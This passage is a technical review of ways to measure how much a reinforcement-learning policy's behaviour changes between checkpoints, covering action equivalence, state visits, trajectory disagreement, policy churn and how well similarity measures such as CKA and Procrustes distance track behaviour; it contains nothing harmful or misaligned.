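The behavioural measure should match how the agent will choose actions in use. Suppose fine-tuning raises the three-action agent's logits from 0.2, 0.1 and 0 to 2, 1 and 0. The order of preference is the same, so an agent that always takes the top action behaves as before, but one that samples its actions goes left 67 percent of the time instead of 37. Papers often don't state which rule they use, and the code may apply one by accident. Keshari checked eleven ProcGen codebases that test on held-out levels. All eleven sampled actions for agents with a policy network, but in nine of them sampling was not explicitly chosen at the point of evaluation.

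### Actions with the same effect

ProcGen gives every game the same 15 actions, though many do nothing or duplicate each other. To find the duplicates, Keshari tried every action from copies of 400 states per game. Two actions counted as equivalent if they led to the same images, rewards and episode endings over that step and four more steps in which the agent did nothing. The number of distinct actions ranged from 4 in Fruitbot to 11 in Starpilot.

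Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability across actions. Depending on the game, 32 to 66 percent of the policies' entropy came from spreading probability among actions with identical effects. Action probabilities can therefore change a lot without any consequences. Suppose three buttons all mean "left", and training changes their probabilities from 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 to 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. The KL divergence is 2.5, which is very large, but the player moves exactly as before.

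Adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before computing the divergence reduces the divergence to 0. The main risk is merging actions that are not equivalent. Keshari's five-step test could miss later effects. Two buttons may also do the same thing in one state but not in another, so it is best to test for equivalence state by state where the simulator allows it.

### Where the agent goes

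The size of the difference between two policies' actions may be a poor guide to how much that difference matters. Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki (2020), in *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit*, built three small grid worlds in which measures of action difference are misleading. In the first, a single different action at a doorway determines whether the agent ever reaches the other side, so two policies with nearly identical actions occupy different areas. In the second, the policies differ only in squares that neither can reach. In the third, the environment is so random that both agents wander aimlessly whatever actions they choose, yet the distance between their actions remains high.

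Comparing the states that each policy visits gave sensible results in all three cases. The total variation formula also works for states. If p(s) and p′(s) are the shares of time that the agent spends in state s before and after the change, the distance is half the sum of |p(s) − p′(s)| over all states. The new door agent spends on average 37 percent of its time outside the first room, which gives the 0.37 in the table.

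Counting visits only works in small environments. When Kanervisto and colleagues divided each state variable into ten ranges, the computation for a walking robot with 24 variables exceeded 64 gigabytes of memory. Their method first fits a mixture of bell curves to the states of all the policies together. It then shifts the centres towards each policy's states separately, and measures the distance between two policies by how far apart their centres are. With 64 curves, these distances varied less between samples of episodes than distances based on a single bell curve fitted to each policy's states.

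Across many checkpoints saved during training, the method showed that agents' behaviour changed most in the early updates and less as returns rose. When plotted, successive checkpoints of PPO agents formed continuous paths on more complicated tasks, while those of another algorithm, A2C, sometimes jumped. The same plot could show an engineer whether a fine-tuned policy has left the path of ordinary training.

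State distances ignore the order of events. Two cars that circle a track in opposite directions pass through the same positions, so they look identical unless the state includes their direction. Measuring state distances also requires running both agents in the environment, which can be slow or, with a real robot, risky.

### How small differences add up over an episode

If two policies disagree with probability ε at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of at least one disagreement in H steps is

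1 − (1 − ε)^H.

If two policies disagree on 1 percent of steps, independently at each step, the chance that they disagree at least once in 100 steps is 63 percent, as with the door agent. Over 500 steps, the chance rises to 99 percent. If they disagree on only 0.1 percent of steps, the chance is nearly 10 percent over 100 steps.

In practice, disagreements between policies tend to cluster, so the average rate alone is not very informative. An average of 1 percent could come from one disagreement in every 100-step episode, or from disagreement at every step of one episode in a hundred. The chance that an episode contains a disagreement is 100 percent in the first case and 1 percent in the second, so it is better to measure that chance directly.

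Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, define such a measure for agents that imitate an expert. One policy, π, plays an episode. In every state it visits, we also draw an action from the other policy, π′. The trajectory disagreement, ρ, is the probability that the two actions differ at least once. If the total reward in an episode always lies between 0 and R, then

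J(π) − J(π′) ≤ R × ρ,

where J is the average return. As long as the actions match, both agents are living through the same episode and earning the same reward. Their returns can differ only in the episodes with a disagreement, which are a fraction ρ of the total, and by at most R in each. For example, if returns lie between 0 and 10 and 5 percent of episodes contain a disagreement, the average returns differ by at most 0.5.

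An older bound multiplies the average disagreement per step by R and by the number of steps. For 1 percent disagreement over 100 steps, this bound equals R, the full range of possible returns, so it rules nothing out. Foster and colleagues also prove that ρ is the same whichever policy plays the episodes, whereas the per-step average can be low on the states one agent visits and high on those the other visits.

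As defined, ρ works best for agents that always take their preferred action. If an agent picks between two actions at random, a second draw from the very same policy will almost certainly differ somewhere in 100 steps, so ρ is close to 1 even when nothing has changed. For agents that sample, a small adjustment fixes this:

1. Record episodes from the old policy, π.
2. At each step, compute π′(a|s)/π(a|s) for the action taken, and replace any ratio above 1 with 1.
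3. Multiply these numbers over each episode, average the products over episodes, and subtract the result from 1.

The result is 0 for two identical policies and 0.63 for the door agent, and the bound on return still holds. Low disagreement guarantees similar returns, but returns can also be similar when disagreement is high, because the agents may disagree about things that never affect the reward.

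In an environment with few states and known transition probabilities, behavioural change can be measured without sampling. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows how to compute the probability that an episode never reaches a state where two deterministic policies choose different actions. The method raises a single matrix to the power of the number of steps.

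Other measures record how far apart two episodes get. *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (2026) runs two policies from the same starting state, finds the largest distance between the two episodes at any step, and averages this over many pairs of runs. The runs use independent randomness, so two runs of an unchanged policy would also drift apart. Anyone using this measure to compare checkpoints should therefore subtract, or at least report, the distance between separate runs of the old policy.

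Timing can also distort a step-by-step comparison. *Novelty Search for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Network Weights* (Jackson and Daley, 2019) compared Atari agents by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of actions into another. The sequences x12345 and 12345x differ at all six positions, but two edits turn one into the other. The KL divergence between their action frequencies is 0 because each action occurs once in both. Edit distance is therefore useful when a new agent does the same things slightly later, but computing it takes time proportional to the square of the sequence length. Jackson and Daley cut their sequences into segments of 500 actions to reduce this time.

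### Policy churn

Behaviour changes constantly during training, and in some agents it changes a great deal. Value-based agents such as DQN have no separate policy network and choose actions by their estimated returns, so when two estimates are close, a slight change in either can switch the action.

In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that a single update changed the preferred action in about 9 percent of states for DoubleDQN and 6 percent for R2D2, two Atari agents. They had asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10 percent of states, and the median answer was 1,000. Late in training, when performance had stopped improving, each update still changed about 5 percent of preferred actions.

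Most of these switches were between actions that were not equivalent, so merging duplicate actions would not have removed them. Churn continued when Schaul and colleagues fixed the training data, so it did not depend on the agent's changing experience. It fell sharply when they trained only a linear function instead of the deep network, or when they used a method that widens the gap between the best action and the rest. Churn also let agents explore well without deliberate random actions, because their preferred actions kept changing. Performance often collapsed when Schaul and colleagues removed both churn and random actions.

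Churn also occurs in agents with a policy network. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, define churn as the change in a network's outputs for inputs outside the batch it has just trained on. PPO limits how far an update should move the probabilities of actions in the current batch, but nothing enforces that limit in other states. Their method, CHAIN, draws a second batch at each update and penalises changes in the network's outputs on it. This reduced churn in DoubleDQN and PPO, and usually raised returns. With PPO networks four times the usual width, CHAIN raised the final return on a simulated four-legged robot from about 3,000 to 4,900.

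The problem persists. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) describes a PPO agent in a four-room maze that learned to avoid a room on the best route, and attributes such failures to churn in the value network's estimates.

Because of churn, a measured change in behaviour needs a reference value, just as a change in activations does. If two DQN checkpoints prefer different actions in 5 percent of states, a single routine update could be the cause. Neighbouring checkpoints from a stable stretch of training can also supply this reference. Multiplying the churn per update by the number of updates would overstate the difference between checkpoints, because many switches reverse earlier ones. Schaul and colleagues estimate that DQN changes its preferred action about a million times per state over a full training run, but any two checkpoints can differ in at most 100 percent of states.

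### What behavioural comparison cannot show

No behavioural measure covers situations that the tests leave out, such as the altered scenes on which Pi0 forgot its tasks. Rare failures are hard to catch even in familiar conditions. If an agent does something harmful in one episode out of 1,000, a test of 100 episodes will miss it about 90 percent of the time. After 1,000 episodes without a failure, the usual 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still about 3 in 1,000.

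Matching actions can also come from different internal processes. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, changed the weights of trained networks step by step while keeping their outputs nearly the same on a fixed set of inputs. Some of these were small recurrent networks that had learned to remember three binary values. The original networks stored each combination of values as a stable pattern of activity. The altered ones still solved the ordinary task with more than 99.9 percent accuracy, but used quite different patterns. However, one altered network recovered less well when Huang and colleagues disturbed its activations, and another gradually lost its memory when it had to wait longer than usual.

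## Whether representational change follows policy change

If a fall in representational similarity always came with a change in behaviour, an engineer could infer the change from similarity alone. Only a few studies have measured both on the same agents, and some of the most direct evidence comes from comparing agents from separate training runs. An engineer usually has two checkpoints from one run, which share a starting point, so a relation that holds across runs may not hold between those checkpoints.

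### MiniGrid: pairs of separately trained agents

Yellapragada's 2020 thesis contains the most direct test. Yellapragada used PPO to train agents to cross an empty grid from the top-left square to the bottom-right in MiniGrid, a collection of simple simulated worlds. The training grids were 5, 6, 8 or 16 squares wide, and the test grids were 5, 6 and 8 squares wide.

For each pair of agents, Yellapragada computed the CKA between the networks' features and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their action probabilities, using states from both agents' episodes. The rank correlation between the two averaged −0.72 over the 12 combinations of training and test grid, where −1 would mean that pairs with higher CKA always had lower divergence.

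In each cell of the table below, the first number is for the original network and the second is for a version with a narrow layer of eight units just before the output.

| Test grid | Trained on 5 × 5 | Trained on 6 × 6 | Trained on 8 × 8 | Trained on 16 × 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | −0.46 / −0.90 | −0.68 / −0.81 | −0.78 / −0.79 | −0.89 / −0.39 |
| 6 × 6 | −0.65 / −0.74 | −0.68 / −0.87 | −0.70 / −0.89 | −0.92 / −0.64 |
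| 8 × 8 | −0.57 / −0.68 | −0.85 / −0.90 | −0.63 / −0.91 | −0.84 / −0.85 |

With a correlation of −0.72, CKA accounts for about half of the variation in how the pairs rank by divergence. It accounts for about a fifth in the weakest setting for the original network (−0.46) and about 85 percent in the strongest (−0.92).

The best-fit line was also more than four times as steep in one setting as in another (0.93 against 0.21), so an engineer who learned on one grid how much divergence to expect at a CKA of 0.8 could be badly wrong on the next. The behavioural measure also mattered. When Yellapragada instead compared how the two policies ranked the actions, the average correlation with CKA was 0.58, where 1 would be perfect.

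These comparisons were between different agents of widely varying skill, not between one agent before and after a change. The plots mix pairs of optimal agents with pairs in which one agent was optimal and the other poor, and such a mixture can produce a strong correlation by itself. Suppose two good agents typically have a CKA of 0.8 and a divergence of 0.05, while a good and a poor agent have a CKA of 0.4 and a divergence of 0.25. The overall correlation is then strongly negative, even if CKA cannot be used to tell which good agents differ most from each other. Engineers care about the differences between good agents because fine-tuning often turns one good policy into another.

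Mixed skill may not be the whole explanation, however. Yellapragada left out agents that took roundabout paths, which removed more pairs for the larger training grids, yet the original network's correlations were strongest for the largest of these grids. Those correlations are less certain, though, because they rest on fewer pairs.

Yellapragada used the narrow layer to test whether the readout weakens the relation. In the original network, two fully connected layers separated the measured features from the actions, so similar features could lead to different policies. The narrow layer left only one set of weights after the measurement, but the average correlation strengthened only to −0.78, so Yellapragada doubted that the readout was weakening the relation.

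The average combines opposite changes, though. For agents trained on the three smaller grids, the correlation strengthened in all nine settings, from an average of −0.67 to −0.83, but it weakened from −0.88 to −0.63 for agents trained on the largest grid. The readout therefore probably explains part of the scatter on the smaller grids, and the results for the largest grid may be too noisy to interpret.

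Small grids also limit what CKA can measure. A 5-by-5 grid has at most 25 squares and the agent can face four ways, so a layer of 64 features can be tested on at most 100 distinct states. By the approximation given earlier, unrelated layers of 64 independent units would score about 0.39 on 100 states. Yellapragada used ordinary CKA without correcting for this bias, so the scores fall in a narrower range.

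CKA seems to give some indication of which agents differ most in function, but not of how much any given pair differs. The thesis goes further and concludes that representational similarity "is not suggestive of functional similarity". The correlations it reports are too strong to support that conclusion, but they leave many exceptions, and the thesis also constructs a pair of classifiers with nearly perfect CKA and opposite outputs.

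### ReSi: 24 measures and other kinds of network

The MiniGrid experiments tested only CKA. The ReSi benchmark has the widest comparison of measures, but it is from outside reinforcement learning. In the relevant test, Klabunde and colleagues took each dataset and trained ten classifiers that differed only in random seed. They then correlated the similarity of each pair's last hidden layers with the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the pair's outputs.

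The table gives some results from the benchmark's 2025 version, for one network and dataset of each kind. A positive number means that more similar layers went with more similar outputs.

| Measure | Graph network | Language model (BERT) | Image classifier (ResNet18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Procrustes, unit norm | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Procrustes, original scale | −0.18 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
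| RSA | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| SVCCA | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| PWCCA | 0.38 | −0.32 | 0.13 |
| Shared nearest neighbours (Jaccard) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Soft matching of correlated units | 0.53 | −0.01 | 0.45 |

No measure did well everywhere. On the image classifier, only three of the 24 reached a correlation of 0.30. With PWCCA on the language model, pairs with more similar layers had more different outputs. The two versions of Procrustes distance differ only in whether they first rescale each matrix to unit norm, but on the graph network rescaling changed the correlation from −0.18 to 0.63. If an engineer reports only one measure with one preparation, a different choice of either could therefore reverse the finding.

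The measures were even worse at predicting differences in accuracy, and none exceeded 0.42 on these three networks. Accuracy summarizes a classifier's outputs coarsely, as return does a policy, so similarity scores may also track return less well than they track action probabilities.

These correlations are weaker than most of those from MiniGrid, which may be because networks that differ only in their seed tend to be about equally good. Their outputs therefore vary over a narrow range, leaving less for a similarity measure to predict. That makes ReSi the better guide to comparing two competent policies, though still a rough one. Ten networks give 45 pairs, but each network appears in nine of them, so the pairs provide less evidence than 45 independent pairs would. Separate seeds also differ in ways that two checkpoints of one run do not.

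### Agents that solve the same task

Some work on agents assumes that similar policies have similar representations. *Population-size-Aware Policy Optimization for Mean-Field Games* (2023) uses CKA to measure how similar two policies are, on the reasoning that similar policies should produce similar outputs in each layer. It found that CKA between the policies for N and N + 1 agents rose with N, following a curve of the form 1 − a/N^b, and concluded that the policies converge. They may, but this conclusion depends on the initial assumption, which the MiniGrid results call into question. CKA scores also varied most in the output layer, the one closest to behaviour, especially when N was small.

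Halvagal and colleagues (2026) trained DQN and PPO agents that solved the same maze but grouped its states differently, so the assumption can fail across runs.

The two algorithms also collect their training data differently, so Halvagal and colleagues trained a third agent on a smaller version of the maze. It learned from its own current episodes, as PPO does, but estimated values, as DQN does. Its activations were organised like DQN's, which suggests that the learning objective caused the difference between DQN and PPO. A low similarity score between two agents may therefore reflect differences in training more than differences in behaviour.

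### Checkpoints from one run

Comparing checkpoints from the same training run looks more promising. Yellapragada also trained ResNet18 and VGG16 image classifiers with two seeds and three learning rates, and compared each network at up to 100 passes through the data with its own earlier checkpoints. As training went on, both the features and the outputs approached their final form, and the relation between CKA and output divergence was nearly linear. For pairs of separately trained classifiers of seven designs, the correlation was −0.75, with many exceptions.

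This correlation does not show that representational change follows policy change, because any two quantities that both move steadily towards a final value will be correlated, even if they are unrelated. The distance between the weights and their final values would probably show a similar line, and the number of training passes left might too. A stricter test would compare neighbouring checkpoints to see whether the intervals with the largest drop in CKA also have the largest change in outputs. The slope also depended on the type of network, so even within a run, an engineer comparing two checkpoints cannot convert a CKA score into a fixed amount of behavioural change.

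The start of training is another exception. Pairs of untrained classifiers had output divergences close to zero regardless of their CKA, because they gave every class nearly the same probability. Similarly, the activations of a policy that has barely begun to learn can change a great deal while its actions remain almost random.

Halvagal and colleagues also found that, in both DQN and PPO, the similarity between all pairs of states first rose. Each agent then kept only the similarities typical of its algorithm, and this pattern appeared before performance peaked. Activations may therefore change well before the return does. This does not show that they change before the policy, because action probabilities can also shift for some time before the return rises.

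### A robot policy that forgets and relearns

Wołczyk and colleagues (2024) provide a better test. Their simulated robot forgot the last two of its four tasks while it learned the first two, and later relearned the forgotten ones. A measure that only drifts with training time could not track both the loss and the recovery. The policy network had four layers of 256 units, and Wołczyk and colleagues computed the CKA between its current and original activations on episodes in which the starting policy had succeeded.

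In the early layers, CKA fell quickly, then rose again as the robot mastered the new jobs and relearned the old ones. It did not recover in the later layers or in the critics. The later layers suggest that the policy had become a different one that could do the same jobs. If the engineer had only the success rate and the early layers, it would have looked as if the original policy had returned.

Wołczyk and colleagues checked this against behaviour. They took the actions that the starting policy chose while pushing an object around a wall, and calculated how likely the fine-tuned policy was to choose them:

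- After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, the policy still gave a high probability to some of these actions, but its success rate on the task had already dropped to zero.
- After 500,000 steps, it gave them a low probability in all the recorded episodes.
- Once it had relearned the task, the probabilities rose again but did not return to their original level.

The later layers agreed with the action probabilities, and the early layers with the success rate. This is the best evidence so far that the CKA of later layers can follow changes in a policy within one run. But it comes from curves and plots for one set of tasks, without a correlation coefficient between the two measures.

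The network's design suggests that changes in its activations helped cause the change in behaviour. It had a separate output layer for each job. While the robot was learning the first two jobs, it rarely reached the last two, which it had already learned, so training probably changed their output layers very little. If so, the early loss of those skills must have come from changes in the shared hidden layers. Most policies have a single output layer, which can change along with the hidden layers, so their activations may account for less of the change in behaviour.

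### Newer studies of checkpoints

Two studies from 2026 tracked networks' internal features through training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) followed a language model with a fixed sparse autoencoder, which described each activation with 32 active features. During training, the overlap between the model's active features and the original model's fell smoothly from 1.0 to 0.716. The drift was concentrated near the output. The largest change in any feature was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27.

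This matches the pattern in the robot policy, where later layers also changed more. But smooth drift in the features does not show that the policy drifted smoothly, since a small change in the logits can switch the most likely token. The autoencoder also left about 52 percent of the activation variance unexplained at the start and 54 percent at the end. It could not detect changes in that part, which may matter to the policy as much as the rest.

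*Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) tracked behaviour more directly. It studied flow policies, which turn random noise into an action, as they moved from training on recorded data to learning from their own experience, when they could no longer train on the recorded data. A policy that continued to imitate the actions in its new, limited dataset overfitted to its own early, mediocre episodes and forgot what it had learned before. The study measured this forgetting as the error in the policy's actions on held-out recorded data. As the policy forgot, the rank of its features (the number of independent directions in which they vary) fell sharply.

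Here the representation and the behaviour deteriorated together within a run. But rank does not measure similarity, because a layer can replace all its patterns and keep the same rank. A stable rank would therefore not show that the policy was unchanged.

### Large changes with opposite results

Fine-tuning that greatly changes a network's activations can either succeed or fail. Takagi (2022), in *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality*, compared three transformers as they learned to control simulated robots: one pre-trained on text (GPT2), one pre-trained on images (iGPT), and one that started from random weights. All three learned by offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent trains on recorded episodes without acting. Each transformer receives a sequence of states, actions and the return still to come, and learns to predict the next action.

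Takagi computed the CKA of each layer before and after 100,000 training steps. For both pre-trained models it was low in nearly every layer. The randomly initialised model kept more of its original structure, especially in the early and middle layers. These were the normalised returns:

| Robot | Pre-trained on text | Pre-trained on images | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 79.5 | 2.6 | 67.7 |
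| HalfCheetah | 48.4 | 1.3 | 48.6 |
| Walker2d | 71.2 | 4.3 | 71.0 |

Both pre-trained models had low CKA scores, but one learned to control the robots and the other, the image model, failed almost completely. A low score therefore does not indicate whether a change was useful. Takagi suspects that the image model failed partly because of its very large gradients, which the training procedure capped at a fixed size.

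The weights of the pre-trained models had changed little, even though the activations had changed greatly. Takagi attributes this to the structure of the transformer, in which each layer adds its output to a running total that passes through the whole network. A change in the first layers therefore reaches every later layer, even if the weights there stay the same.

The low CKA here cannot be compared with a change in policy, because a language model that has never received a robot's state has no sensible policy to begin with. The result is better evidence about adapting a network to a new kind of input than about fine-tuning an agent that already works.

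*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) studied reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers. It fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on labels from a weaker model, with a penalty to keep it close to its original state. The penalty generally reduced the CKA and CCA distances from the original, but the best checkpoint was not the one that had moved least. Learning a task requires some change, so the highest similarity score is not necessarily the best result.

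### Predicting what a network forgets

*RL's Razor* (2025) compared activation change and behavioural change as predictors of forgetting. Its main test used a small network trained to classify pictures of digits and clothing. The study then fine-tuned copies of this network on the digits alone, some by reinforcement learning and others on example answers. The copies only had to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even picture, so many different output distributions were equally good. The study measured how much accuracy each copy lost on clothing.

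It then fitted a curve relating forgetting to each measure of change. The figures below are R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explained.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original to fine-tuned | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, fine-tuned to original | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Change in activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Change in weights | 0.34 to 0.58 |

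The output measures were computed only on the new task, yet they predicted forgetting on the old one. Activation measures predicted it much less well, and no better than the best weight measures, because the same amount of activation change went with different amounts of forgetting under the two training methods. When forgetting was plotted against KL divergence, both methods followed the same curve.

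This is a strong reason for an engineer who can compute action probabilities to look at them first. But the activation measures were plain distances, with the drawbacks described earlier, and CKA or Procrustes distance might have done better. The network was also very small. In language models, the R² for KL divergence was lower, at 0.71.

### Limiting the change in activations

These correlations cannot show whether a change in activations causes a change in the policy. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) tested this by intervening in PPO. PPO normally limits each update using the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. Once this ratio passes a set limit, such as 1.2, that action in that state stops pushing the policy further in the same direction. The study found that this safeguard failed when the policy's last hidden layer had deteriorated.

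To see why, suppose only one unit in the layer still works, with an activation of 1 in state A and 2 in state B, and the agent initially chooses between two actions with probability 0.5 each. PPO raises the first action's logit weight until the action's probability in state A reaches its limit of 0.6, which requires a gap of about 0.41 between the two logits. State B uses the same weights with twice the activation, so its gap is 0.81 and the action's probability is 0.69. The ratio of new to old probability in state B is therefore 1.38, well over the limit of 1.2. PPO stopped updating on state B once the ratio there passed the limit, but the updates for state A kept raising it. In a healthy layer, the two states would have more distinct activations, so an update for one would affect the other less.

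Performance eventually collapsed in three of the six Atari games and three of the four simulated robot tasks. In a collapsed Atari agent, every unit in the last hidden layer had stopped responding. The logits then depended only on constants, so the agent had the same, nearly uniform action probabilities in every state. In this extreme case, the activations fully determine how the behaviour changed. CKA cannot measure this change because a layer that never varies has a norm of zero after centring, and the formula divides by that norm.

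The intervention penalized changes in the layer's pre-activations, the values its units compute before applying their nonlinear function. At each update, the penalty was the squared difference between the current values and those of the policy that had collected the data. On the Atari games Phoenix and NameThisGame, agents with the penalty kept more independent directions in their activations and had fewer dead units. Their action probabilities exceeded PPO's limits by less, and none of these agents collapsed. Each comparison covered 15 runs, which varied in how many times PPO reused each batch of data.

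This is better evidence of a causal link than any correlation, but it applies to a narrow situation. While the representation was rich, its quality had no significant correlation with how far the policy exceeded PPO's limits. The study's causal claim is mainly limited to the period around a collapse, and most engineers who compare two working checkpoints are outside that period.

The penalty also limits policy change almost by construction. The logits are a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, so if those activations barely change during an update, the logits can change much only if the final layer's weights do. The experiment therefore shows that keeping the activations stable helps keep the policy stable, but not that the policy must change whenever the activations do.

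Testing that would require the opposite intervention, which holds the policy fixed but lets the activations change. Wołczyk and colleagues ran most of this experiment. In one version of their robot training, they penalised the KL divergence between the old and new policies on stored states from the old tasks. The robot then completed all four tasks in 80 percent of episodes, while plain fine-tuning did no better than training from scratch. But they tracked CKA only during plain fine-tuning, so we don't know how much the hidden layers changed while the penalty preserved the old behaviour.

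## When a high score hides a changed policy

A CKA of 0.99 between two checkpoints does not make it safe to skip the behavioural tests. In the four-state example, the score is 0.9999 even though the policy chooses the wrong action in half the states. In trained networks, CKA can stay high when the change is in low-variance directions, the readout, a few rare states, or the average activation, which centring removes.

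### Weak directions

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* tested how much of a layer can be deleted before a similarity score detects the change. It removed principal directions, weakest first, from the last layer of BERT, a language model with 768 units per layer. It then compared the remaining directions with the full layer, and used them to train a simple classifier to tell positive sentences from negative ones. A deletion counted as detectable once the score showed a bigger difference between the reduced and full layers than between BERT models trained from different random seeds.

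The classifier was right 80 percent of the time with the full layer, and guessing would give 50 percent.

| Measure | Directions deleted before detection | Directions left | Classifier accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 346 | 75% |
| Procrustes | About 85% | 115 | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 23 | 63% |

By the time CKA registered the deletion, the classifier had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

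The threshold in this test is lenient for comparing two checkpoints from one run. Ordinary drift within a run is usually much smaller than the gap between seeds, so an engineer who used drift as the reference value would notice the deletion sooner. The ranking of the measures could also change, because each measure has its own threshold.

Procrustes distance probably did better than CKA because it gives weak directions more weight. For example, if a layer has two principal directions with strengths (singular values) of 10 and 3, and training cuts the second to 1 but leaves the readout alone, that direction contributes a third as much to the logits as before. This could easily change the preferred action. Mean CCA is still 1 and CKA is 0.997, while the squared Procrustes distance, with both layers scaled to unit norm, is 0.037 out of a possible 2. Procrustes distance has therefore moved by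 1.8 percent of its range and CKA by 0.3 percent. Both changes are small enough to overlook, but the change in Procrustes distance is easier to tell apart from ordinary drift.

PWCCA reacted soonest to the deletion, but it also reacts strongly to differences that matter less. By that measure, layer 7 of one BERT model was further from layer 7 of a model trained from another seed than from any other layer in its own network. To weigh both kinds of error, *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* correlated each measure's scores with differences in accuracy. These are the rank correlations for language models, where 1 would be perfect:

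| What varied, and what accuracy was on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and deleted directions; sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Seed and choice of layer; sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Fine-tuning seed; trick sentences | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds; antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds; numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

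Procrustes distance was more consistent than the other measures but not clearly better. It came within 0.02 of the best measure in four of the five rows, but was the best in only one. On image classifiers, its average correlation was about the same as CKA's.

The row for trick sentences comes closest to a comparison of two checkpoints, because all 100 models started from the same pre-trained BERT. The models did about equally well on ordinary sentences. On the trick sentences, which are pairs that share words but don't follow from one another, their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent. The similarity measures used only activations on ordinary sentences, and their correlation of about 0.5 means they captured part of this difference. Many pairs of models could still look alike on familiar inputs and behave very differently on unfamiliar ones.

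The deletion test relied on a newly trained classifier, so it doesn't show that a network's own readout uses the weak directions. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* provides evidence that a few directions can strongly affect a network's own answers. Its sparse autoencoder described a small language model's activations with 12,288 features. Removing a small set of features linked to arithmetic from the trained model cut accuracy on grade-school maths problems from 35.8 to 24.2 percent. Removing a set linked to formatting changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, and removing random sets of the same size had almost no effect. Whether CKA would detect the loss of the arithmetic features depends on how much of the layer's variance they account for.

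### Changes in the readout

Yellapragada built pairs of networks with nearly identical activations and opposite outputs. Both networks in a pair used the same frozen image classifier as a base. Each masked part of the base's 512 output features and trained a final layer to tell cats from dogs. One learned from correct labels and the other from inverted labels, so the second called cats dogs and dogs cats.

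Yellapragada measured CKA and CCA on the features before the mask, and both were 0.99 for every pair of networks. But the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their outputs was as high as 0.59, compared with about 0.69 for networks that never agree. The divergence varied with the amount of masking and was lowest, at 0.29, for the least accurate pair (89.5 percent, compared with 97.7 for the best). Less accurate networks are probably also less confident, so they disagree less strongly.

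No other activation measure would have detected the change, because both networks computed the same features with the same frozen weights. The inverted labels are artificial, but freezing the early layers and fine-tuning only the last one is a common way to adapt a network with little compute. Comparing the logits as well would reveal such a change.

### Whether high similarity guarantees similar function

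*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity. Because of how the proof defines its terms, Yellapragada's cat and dog networks are not a counterexample, though they look like one.

The proof concerns information a predictor could use. Two representations are functionally similar on a task if a predictor that already has one of them gains nothing from the other. They are representationally similar if this holds when the task is to reconstruct the input. The right answer to any task depends only on the input, so a second representation that adds nothing about the input adds nothing about the answer either.

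These definitions concern what an ideal readout could extract from each representation. Almudévar and Ortega state that the networks' existing readouts need not agree. Yellapragada's two networks have the same features and therefore the same information about cats and dogs, so they count as functionally similar even though they give opposite answers.

The experiments have the same limitation. They use stitching, which attaches one network's early layers to another network's readout through a small trained map called a stitcher. Almudévar and Ortega divide the stitched network's accuracy by the normal accuracy of the network that supplied the readout. They repeat this with the two networks' roles swapped and keep the lower ratio.

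The test puts a newly trained map in front of a fixed readout and uses that same readout on both sides of the comparison, so it never compares the first network's own answers with the second's. The two networks in Yellapragada's pair have identical features, so a stitcher that changed nothing would reproduce the second network's answers exactly, and the ratio would be 1 in both directions.

The theorem and the frozen-base experiment are therefore compatible. If two checkpoints match exactly, the new layer still contains everything the old policy needed in the probe states. A suitable readout could therefore recover the old behaviour, but the new policy's actual readout may produce different behaviour.

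In the proofs, "similar" also means exactly equivalent, which real checkpoints never are. To cover intermediate cases, Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. They measured representational similarity as the share of each layer's variance that a map from the other layer could explain. As this share approached 1, so did the probability that the accuracy ratio was above 0.95.

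That evidence is useful but limited for policies. Explained variance gives little weight to low-variance directions, so in the four-state example a regression explained 99 percent of the variance even though the agent went the wrong way in half the states. A ratio of 0.95 is also a lenient standard for an agent whose mistakes can add up over an episode. Almudévar and Ortega tested only image classifiers, and none of them were transformers.

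### Rare decisive states

A similarity score summarises all the probe states, so it dilutes a change that affects only a few. Suppose an engineer records ten episodes of 100 steps in a maze, and each episode passes through one junction. The layer has ten units, each with an activation of 1 or −1 in every state. Each unit averages zero across the recorded states, and no two units are correlated. Unit 1 determines whether the agent turns left or right. After further training, unit 1 has the opposite sign in the ten junction states but is otherwise unchanged and still uncorrelated with the other nine units.

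Unit 1 now agrees with its old self in 990 states and disagrees in 10, so the correlation is (990 − 10)/1,000, or 0.98. In CKA, each of the nine unchanged units contributes 1 and unit 1 contributes 0.98², or 0.96:

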